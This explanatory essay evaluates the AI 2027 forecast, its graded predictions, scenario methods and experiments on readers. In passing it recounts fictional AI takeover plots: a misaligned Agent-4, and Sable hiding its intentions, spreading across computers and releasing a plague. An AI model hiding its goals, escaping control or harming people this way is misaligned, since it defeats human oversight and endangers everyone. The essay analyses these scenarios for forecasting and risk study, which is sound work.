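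Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, against $18 billion in the scenario. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, though the largest single training run may have been an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done one substantially larger than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies keep such figures secret.

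The most obvious miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. AI 2027 started from a score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Participants in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite were also too optimistic. They predicted 88% for the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

The result for this item depends heavily on the starting score. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, an outside check, put the best score at around 65% at the time of publication and 75% later, which is 10 points of the predicted 20-point gain, or half. The final scores in the two checks are almost identical, but the starting scores differ by seven points, which is enough to more than double the grade.

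Lifland and Kokotajlo compared progress in coding time horizons, the measure on which their dates depended most, with two curves. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had originally published, which titotal had shown did not come from the model. They were right to print both figures, since the first is a better test of the model and the second of what they told the public. Because of the faulty graph, whether progress was on schedule depends on which curve is used.

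The worst result was 17%, for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo explained that uplift had grown at about the expected rate, not at 17% of it, but from a lower starting point. After the launch, METR had published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down, and the team concluded that it had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what it had originally believed for the start of the year. In a comment under the post on the AI Futures Project's blog, the team told a reader that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh.

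The explanation is plausible but not very reassuring. Uplift drives the scenario's feedback loop, and a wrong starting level can throw off a forecast as easily as a wrong slope. Uplift is also the item with the poorest data. The same reader pointed out that almost all of it, except METR's study, came from self-reports, which that study had found unreliable.

Among its qualitative predictions, AI 2027 was right that burrito-ordering assistants would struggle to find users and that coding agents would take off. It put its leading company three to nine months ahead of rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead at zero to two months. They also counted Grok's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible miss, since AI 2027 had predicted that incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 would not happen again unless users provoked them.

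### The choices behind 65%

The headline figure depends on how the grades are combined. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* combines them within each category first and then across categories. A footnote explains that seven of the 15 measurable predictions concern computing power, so averaging all 15 would let that subject dominate. The authors consider computing power less informative than direct measures of what AIs can do.

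Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seven predictions about computing power each score 1.0, meaning exactly on schedule, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, each score 0.5. The average is 0.73 across the 15 predictions but 0.60 if each of the five categories counts equally.

With the real grades, combining the predictions by category gave a pace of 58–66%, depending on the method, while taking them all together gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. AI 2027 has the takeoff lasting through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those periods by the pace gives the new dates, so they depend on which figure is used.

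| Way of combining the grades | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 grades can therefore imply a date for superintelligence almost a year and a half earlier or later. Lifland and Kokotajlo give a range of late 2027 to mid-2029 for their headline figure. They then push that range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before.

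The authors combined the grades in a way that made AI 2027 look less accurate than the obvious alternative would have, which is evidence against the suspicion that they graded themselves generously. They also published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation with different weights. Outside graders were not consistently harsher. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and estimated that reality was only about a month behind the scenario.

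But the authors wrote the predictions, chose which ones counted as measurable, set the starting values and decided what each vague sentence meant. Readers found several places where these choices mattered. One asked how they could grade the leading company's lead without naming the company. The same reader noticed that companies were now releasing their best coding agents within weeks, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain uses its models privately for months. One of the authors agreed and admitted forgetting to mention it. Another reader objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make bioweapons was "on track". The authors had cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to apply stricter safeguards, but Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for them, and OpenAI that it expected upcoming models to reach the higher risk level. Some successes were also easy, and Lifland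 and Kokotajlo acknowledged that one long passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

The grades can also change quickly. The team stopped at the end of 2025, so it left out the models of early 2026. Within a few months, Lifland thought valuations had caught up with the scenario, which would move the valuation grade from 44% to roughly on schedule.

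A harder problem is that 2025 was easier to forecast than the years after it. The authors considered their account best grounded up to the end of 2026, and the disputed part of the plot begins after that. A pace multiplier assumes that events will follow the same path at a different speed. The pace could jump if AI learns to do research without people. If it never does, events will stop following the path at some point, and no multiplier calculated from revenue and benchmark scores will show that in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be difficult to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. The bet with Kulveit will be a stricter test because it runs until April 2028 and has outside judges.

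## Whether a story adds evidence

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* only because it names dates and events. Those details also open it to the objection, from probability theory, that a forecast becomes less likely to come true as it gets more specific.

### What each detail costs

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. The chance that China steals a leading AI model in February 2027 using an insider's credentials can't be higher than the chance that it steals one at any time that year, by any method. Adding a detail to a story can't make the story more probable, and nearly always makes it less so.

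Adding details to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people often judge that it does. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this error, the conjunction fallacy, in their 1983 paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One of their experiments took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations that year. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the version with the invasion and 0.14% for the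 version without it.

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe. No one in Istanbul contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. A reader of *AI 2027* likewise sees only one version, the detailed one. Marcus's complaint about vividness describes this same effect, though only experiments on readers of AI scenarios could measure how strongly it influences them.

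Writers can make the same error. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a blog post the AI Futures Project published in autumn 2025, warns in a footnote that an author who has written out a scenario "in painstaking detail" may come to overestimate its likelihood. The *AI 2027* team went through many drafts, so this warning applies to them too.

If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing can easily miss how unlikely the whole story is.

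### When multiplying misleads

The steps in a real story are rarely independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Any single step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises from 11%, the figure for independent steps, to about 31%. The chance of all ten can't exceed 80%, however closely the steps are linked.

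The steps from Agent-1 to Agent-4 in *AI 2027* have common causes, so a world that reaches the first few is more likely to reach the rest. The theft in February and the 6–4 vote don't follow from fast AI progress in the same way, and each makes the whole plot considerably less likely.

A story's ending is also at least as likely as the story itself. If twenty mutually exclusive stories end in a loss of control over AI, and each has a 2% chance of happening, then each would probably be wrong as a forecast, but the chance of losing control would be at least 40%.

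Yudkowsky calls the opposite error the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone divides a claim into many stages, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. He sees three ways this can go wrong. People forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, in which case the world may be different from what they expected. They hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They also leave out other routes to the same result.

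His example is a calculation by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. But once Trump had survived the first few stages, he was clearly a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so 50% was too low for the later ones.

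The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same kind of calculation for AI in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He multiplied the probabilities of six premises (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) and got about a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and five to the last raises it from 5% to about 13%.

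Marcus's calculation, which gives each of eight steps a 5% chance, makes all three mistakes Yudkowsky describes. But pointing out the fallacy only partly defends *AI 2027*. The fallacy is to argue that an outcome is unlikely because one route to it is long. Avoiding it doesn't make the route itself any more likely, and *AI 2027* gives a specific route with dates. The conjunction objection is therefore a sound criticism of *AI 2027* as a prediction of events, but a weak argument that AI will stay under human control.

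### What a story can show a reader

A story can bring up a possibility that a reader has missed, but it can't be evidence in the way a measurement is, because writing it doesn't change the world. Someone who thinks AI could never take power because it has no hands may learn from *AI 2027* that AI could persuade officials to build it robots. They then have a reason to raise their estimate of the chance that AI takes power, which they wouldn't have if they had already considered this route.

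Even for the first reader, the reason is fairly weak. A good writer can find a plausible path to almost any ending, as Yitzi did with a delayed intelligence explosion and titotal with mediocre AI. A plausible path shows that an outcome is possible, but a writer has to compare it with other paths to show that the outcome is likely.

The better argument for stories is that they make people state what they would otherwise leave out. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one unstated premise. About a third of the causal claims were unstated. The models inferred these missing premises, so the figures are approximate, though human coders checked a sample.

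Writing a story requires more of those causal claims, because the author must keep deciding what happens next. The AI Futures Project gives an example from its work on a later scenario, which recommends policies for the US government. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. Writing the story taught the team that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways to verify it, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist yet. The team added a crash program earlier in the story to develop that technology, and changed its policy priorities.

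Supporters also say that a story makes critics name the step they reject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, presents both this argument and the skeptics' reply that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Koçak and colleagues found that there are usually particular steps to argue about, since optimists and pessimists on existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, disagreed about how fast AI will become capable and whether people could recover from its failures, but not about whether extinction would be bad.

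Buterin found such a step in *AI 2027* when he asked what had happened to all the other AIs. But it can be unfair to demand that a skeptic name one. A skeptic who accepts that each of ten steps has an 80% chance can still reject the story without objecting to any single step.

A story's dated predictions can also be graded, as AI 2027's authors did for 2025, but a correct prediction doesn't show that the forecaster understood the cause. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog recalled an investment broker who had warned of the American housing bubble since 2006. After the crash, television networks kept inviting him back, and he told viewers to return to the gold standard and prepare for hyperinflation, though his correct prediction was a poor reason to believe his other claims.

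Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule for the industry because no company wanted to fall behind. If AI companies treated *AI 2027* as a schedule, its correct predictions would be weaker evidence of foresight.

### The charge of science fiction

Bender dismissed *AI 2027* as "just science fiction". Kokotajlo doesn't accept that sounding like science fiction counts against a claim. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, he wrote that critics had made this charge for decades but that it was getting harder to make "with a straight face". He argued that the largest technology companies now say they will build superintelligence soon, and that some of the most cited AI scientists say it could kill everyone.

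He is right that genre is a bad test of truth. Novelists wrote about going to the Moon long before anyone went there. Sarma and colleagues go further and credit science fiction with "predictive value for discontinuous change", giving cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy as examples. But they list only successes, and judging how well science fiction predicts also requires counting the futures it described that never happened.

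Kokotajlo's evidence is weaker than his principle. Companies that sell AI have an interest in saying that superintelligence is near. The scientists are more credible, but their warnings support the claim that there is a general danger, not the events of a particular plot. Some suspicion of stories that resemble thrillers is also reasonable, because writers tend to choose events that hold a reader's attention, as Kokotajlo complained in 2021, and real events need not do so.

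### Stories as tests of policy

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a use for stories that doesn't require them to come true. The AI Futures Project challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes things better. It calls being unable to do so "a big red flag", but a plan that has such a scenario has passed only a first test.

Some of the blog post's examples are persuasive. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to describe it, that they have no actual proposal. Someone who wants the government to retrain displaced workers must say which jobs those workers will move into and how long until AI can do those jobs too. The post also quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI. Gwern asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead if China then declared a national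 emergency and started catching up.

Another part of the test is whether every actor in the story is already doing what best serves its interests. If the plan works only because a country or company overlooks an obvious advantage, the author must explain why. One reader objected that this assumes too much rationality, and offered President Trump's tariffs as a counterexample. The AI Futures Project answered that a plan may rely on irrational behavior if its author gives an argument for expecting it. Another reader noticed that a scenario also contains unstated assumptions about who may make decisions, who can overrule them and who will comply without being forced to. Hanna thought *AI 2027* had left out much the same questions.

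The choice of scenario can determine the result of a policy test. The AI Futures Project tests liability laws, which make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, in its own scenario for 2027. In that scenario, liability does nothing to help OpenBrain decide whether to keep using Agent-4. But this mostly shows that liability fails if *AI 2027* is right about the danger. The same law might work well if the main risk is criminals misusing AI. The team acknowledges this and says the method at least gets people to argue about which future is more plausible.

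It also acknowledges the drawbacks of scenarios. A scenario doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of, because nobody wants to read a sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A writer can become more confident while still confused about whatever the story skipped. The team thinks the biggest risk may be becoming too attached to one future, and it recommends writing several scenarios.

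Other organizations start with several scenarios. In June 2026, the British government's science office, GO-Science, published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. None includes new action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each and see what changes. GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* also offers five scenarios as starting points for planning, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion.

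A set like this makes readers less likely to mistake one future for the forecast. But if the real future may contain pieces of every scenario, almost nothing that happens can show that the set was wrong. *AI 2027* took the risk of being shown wrong, which these organizations avoided.

### A takeover story with disclaimed details

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story that they don't offer as a prediction. The middle part of the book follows Sable, an AI made by a company called Galvanic. Sable hides its intentions, spreads to other computers, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered plague that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Eventually it no longer needs people.

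Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know how such a contest would end but not how it would unfold. Yudkowsky has long compared this to chess, where an amateur playing the best program can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares disclaim the details of their story about Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the objection that each added detail makes a forecast less probable doesn't apply to them. They assert only the ending, which the rest of the book has to support. But nobody can grade the story the way Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027, because no event before superintelligence would count against it. Even with the disclaimer, the story may make the ending feel more likely by giving it causes. In Tversky and Kahneman's study in Istanbul, forecasters rated a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations as more likely when it was paired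 with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, reviewed the book for *The Atlantic* under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". He found no evidence-based scientific case for its claims. He also thought that such warnings, however sincere, serve the AI industry by making its products seem all-powerful. Critics made the same charge of hype against *AI 2027*, and saying that the plot is not a prediction does not answer it.

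Some people who fear superintelligence didn't like the story either. Alexander, who had helped write *AI 2027*, reviewed the book on his blog and thought the Sable plot sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction. *Asterisk*'s reviewer, who also takes the danger seriously, objected that the book's argument needs a sudden leap in AI's abilities but hardly argues for one, and the Sable story begins with such a leap. So even a story that its authors don't defend in detail can help readers find the assumption the argument depends on.

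### Separating the writers from the estimators

If vivid stories distort people's estimates, one remedy is to have one group write the stories and another estimate their probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this a regular institution. It mentions *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay as early attempts to imagine AI disasters, but describes work of this kind as "inchoate".

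Their model is an exercise that the US Treasury runs for insurers. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive cesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. The scenario also specifies the wind and the neighborhoods under the plume, and each insurer calculates what it would have to pay. No such attack has happened, so insurers can't work out the answer from past claims.

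For AI, one body would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group with experience in underwriting insurance would then estimate how often such an event might happen and how much it would cost. The first body would combine these figures with estimates for known risks, publish them along with the story, and start again with a new story.

A disaster's expected yearly loss is its yearly frequency times its average loss. In an invented example, a disaster expected once in 200 years that costs $400 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who considers only past events but has some chance, π, of thinking of the imagined disaster anyway. On average, the analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π) times the disaster's expected loss, or $1.5 billion a year if π is 25%.

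This result is less impressive than it looks, because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' own estimates. If those estimates are far too high, the analyst who ignored the story may be closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety". A single exaggerated catastrophe could push the total past the point at which a regulator bans or delays a technology, especially in the early rounds, when few other estimates balance it. They think a separate group of underwriters would help because it can read an alarming story skeptically and give it a very low frequency, but this doesn't work if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers.

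The Treasury's exercise is also only a partial precedent. Insurers mainly estimate how large their losses would be, not how likely the attack is, and likelihood is the harder question for AI. Estimators would also have to decide which events to include. The probability of that exact bomb at that exact corner is practically zero, so a useful estimate has to cover all events of roughly that kind. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details of a story define the kind.

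They also warn that writers may prefer overly dramatic events, that disasters can trigger one another, and that a misaligned AI might study the published stories and do something else. They suggest trying the idea out, which is reasonable because their mathematics can't show that the underwriters would be right.

### What the RAND review found missing

The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues covers surveys, prediction markets and computer models as well as scenarios. Language models wrote most of its prose, and the human authors directed them and checked the text and citations. Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback. The review only briefly discusses the arguments for and against scenarios. Most of the gaps it identifies concern forecasting in general, but several of these also apply to *AI 2027*.

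Single teams or individuals usually build the influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. titotal's critique shows what outside checking can find. Sarma and colleagues recommend paying people to attack leading forecasts and construct situations in which those forecasts fail. They also recommend listing the assumptions of different models side by side.

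AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a record of predicting it. The review suggests scoring forecasters on events six to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. A dated story can supply such events, which is an advantage over a forecast that gives only a year for AGI. But the review also warns that accuracy on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. It rates trends in computing power as highly robust evidence and specific dates for AGI as weak evidence.

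Sarma and colleagues also complain that forecasts often don't help anyone make decisions. An official who is told that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a given policy would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask what would happen under different choices, and they see scenario planning as a way to find such questions. *AI 2027* explores different choices once, when its committee votes on Agent-4.

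### AI 2027 under these rules

Under rules like these, Kokotajlo's team could have written the same plot, but other people would have estimated the chance of each event. FutureSearch's forecast was a step in this direction, but it used the team's own model and covered only the superhuman coder. The hundred or so reviewers commented on drafts, which is different from estimating those chances.

The estimators would have needed broader questions than the plot itself poses, because the exact events are too specific to be worth estimating.

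| Event in *AI 2027* | A question for outside estimators |
|---|---|
| A superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 | How likely is one by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035? |
| China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 | If a company has such a model, how likely is any government to steal it within a year? |
| Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned | If AI automates AI research, how likely is it to have goals its makers did not intend? |
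| The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it | If there are similar warning signs, how likely is the company to continue? |
| The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 | If people lose control of such an AI, how many are likely to die? |

The numbers would have belonged beside the story rather than in a supplement that few people opened. The front page would have given a very small probability for the whole plot and a larger one for a loss of control by any route. The slowdown ending would have carried a note that its authors had chosen the outcome in advance. A third scenario, and perhaps a fourth, would have covered slower AI progress or governments stopping it.

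These changes would have answered much of Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities and made it harder for newspapers to confuse a mode with a median. They would not have produced numbers that everyone could accept. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, experienced forecasters and specialists spent months debating threats to humanity. Their final median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among the forecasters and 3% among the AI specialists. A risk estimate published with *AI 2027* could therefore have differed about eightfold depending on which group supplied it.

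## What experiments show about readers

A forecast can change how likely readers think an event is, how much they worry about it, and how far they trust the people who wrote the forecast. These effects can occur independently, though people debating AI 2027 often merge them. Someone might finish AI 2027 more worried than before, with the same estimate of the odds and less trust in its authors.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to read AI 2027. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and their list of questions included whether the person had read AI 2027. They don't report any effect of reading it. Any difference would be hard to interpret, because people who already expect fast progress are probably more likely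 to read the scenario.

The scenario's largest audience is just as poorly understood. A YouTube video about AI 2027 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and, according to *New Video* (Messinger and Floyd, 2026), more than 10 million by the following March. The average viewer watched 29% of it, so at most about three in ten watched it all. In *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, the video team admits that it has no good data on who is watching or "whether it changes behavior".

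The available evidence therefore comes from other texts, most of them much shorter.

### Changing readers' estimates

The closest thing to a test of a narrative forecast used an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, and randomly assigned each to read one of four short texts. He chose the Aschenbrenner excerpt as a vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The other texts were the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including one that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

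Their answers shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold firm and distinct worldviews. His sample is too small to show that, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. A study with groups that small can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more, which would be a huge effect for less than five minutes of reading. Many of the experts also had little room to become more concerned, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

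Members of the public change their estimates more readily, though not always in the direction the argument supports. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, then showed each person one argument and asked again. In the first round, described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, counterarguments appeared under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. In the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The counterarguments probably explain the reversal, but the rounds also differed in other ways, such as how people entered their answers.

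AI Impacts had also included a dummy argument. It was presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Out of eleven arguments, it ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates but third from the top when people rated how compelling each argument was. Since an irrelevant argument seemed more compelling than most of the relevant ones, a forecast's success at persuading readers doesn't show whether it is accurate.

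The argument that experts themselves take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising estimates. It included 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. One commenter suggested that people had moved toward this figure from higher guesses, since the median estimate before reading was 11%. If so, printing a probability beside a story, as critics of AI 2027 would like, could make some readers less alarmed than the story alone would, though that is not a reason to omit the number.

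*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger shift. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

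| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, plausibly because they had heard the fewest arguments before. The drop among experts comes from just two people. The study had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. People who answer the same question again an hour later, after such a talk, may also sense which answer the organizers hope for. Unlike in the first AI Impacts poll, the counterarguments did not push estimates down, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them, whereas readers of AI 2027 can look for answers to their objections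 only in the text.

A small pilot with 42 people from a chat group for LessWrong followers used a scenario closer to AI 2027's plot. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly self-improving AI. They had to decide whether to launch an immediate strike, and 38% of them authorized it. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries over the next 100 years. Those who had imagined the crisis gave higher estimates for all four, including 19% for a robust mutual pause in AI development, compared with 13% in the other group.

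Marcus had worried that a story about rivalry with China would encourage hawks. The pilot's evidence on this is mixed. The scenario made cooperation seem more likely, but more than a third of its readers chose war. Each group had about 21 people, so a single extreme answer can move an average by several points. The effect could also come from having to make the decision, which readers of AI 2027 are not asked to do.

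### Worry and the date

Yudkowsky thought the year in AI 2027's title attracted attention in 2025. The best experiment on near dates found little sign that they also make people more worried. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told American adults that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. The earliest date was about as far off as 2027 was when AI 2027 came out.

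According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss among the 2,440 participants. The three treatment groups combined were somewhat more concerned than the control group, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Participants' own predictions of when jobs would disappear hardly changed.

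UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, a short timeline would be less effective at mobilizing people, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. An effect can also be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ. The safer conclusion is that moving the date closer by decades made little difference to worry about jobs, though the result might be different for extinction.

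Vividness has a clearer effect. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. In it, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more, and readers' ratings of the stories' vividness explained the difference. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was set in a hypothetical future.

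This finding supports the idea that a story can worry people about something that has not happened. It may not apply fully to AI 2027, because that story follows companies, committees and numbered AIs instead of an individual victim.

Concern can also rise without a clear change in belief. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, participants were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether participants changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the belief most relevant to AI 2027.

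The result on society is firmer than the one on safety testing, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. For safety testing, they asked two different questions, always in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence may come from the difference between the questions. They also compared this group only with its own earlier answers.

The main part of their experiment is relevant to Bender's complaint that AI 2027 describes models as thinking and having "drives". Another 718 people read neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, written either in wording that made the systems sound human or in plainer wording. For most questions, the evidence favored little or no difference between the two versions. Bender may still be right that such words are inaccurate, but they seem to affect readers less in one sitting than she and other critics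 assume. The experiment did not test whether the words make a fictional villain more believable, or how they affect people who read them every day.

Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action either. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out which messages would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They showed people sets of four short messages, drawn from 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Existential risk came last of six themes, well behind jobs and children. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, argue that AI 2027 "feels" unrealistic to people because they have no intuition for exponential growth, but they did not test this. Their method also measures only the messages' relative strength, so messages about extinction could move many people and still come last.

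### When details help and when they backfire

The forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's Istanbul experiment judged a more detailed story more likely. Details can also give readers something to reject, as *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 1,007 and 894 people. Some participants wrote stories about their own lives with an AI that suggested how to continue. In one experiment, the story was that cuts to science funding had left the participant waiting 14 months for a medical specialist. In the other, it was that a cyberattack had knocked out satellites. For comparison, some people read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the AI to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

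Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. Its effect on policy views varied more, from 0.16 for science funding to 0.54 for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. By the same logic, a story about AI takeover may change fewer minds as the subject becomes more familiar, which would fit the pattern at Harvard.

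The 14-month wait was the second most common theme in participants' descriptions of both what had worked and what had not. It helped some picture the consequences, while others thought no one would wait that long. One person found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that "more specificity is not always more credible."

But complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where the stories changed policy views more. Doubting the details apparently did not stop people in general from being persuaded. Critics of AI 2027 may therefore be right that a committee vote or spy plot is implausible, but wrong to expect readers to dismiss the danger because of it. Neither experiment was about AI, and neither asked whether participants now thought the event more likely, which is different from feeling that a cyberattack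 would affect their lives.

### Trust in the authors

None of these experiments measured whether reading the texts changed how much people trusted their authors. Field came closest by asking whether the arguments and evidence in each text were plausible and convincing. Russell's excerpt did best. One expert complained that counting progress in orders of magnitude reminded them of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated from the number of transistors on a chip to human-level intelligence. Another objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field published only a selection of such comments, so it is unclear how many experts shared these objections.

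Viewers of the 80,000 Hours video were mostly enthusiastic, and 97.3% of those who rated it gave it a thumbs-up. Some complained that it was speculative and alarmist, overstated what language models could do, and framed the story as a contest between the United States and China. But people who distrust a video can close it without rating it, and they still add to its view count.

Trust is the most relevant measure for Yudkowsky's objection that a missed date would damage the credibility of the authors and of others who warn about AI. Single-session studies cannot test this. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to read AI 2027, a plain summary of its probabilities or an unrelated text, then asking each group about the odds, their worry and their trust in the authors. A year later, they would tell half of the participants how the authors had revised their dates, then question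 everyone again. The first round would have to take place before the end of 2027, while readers still don't know how the year turned out.

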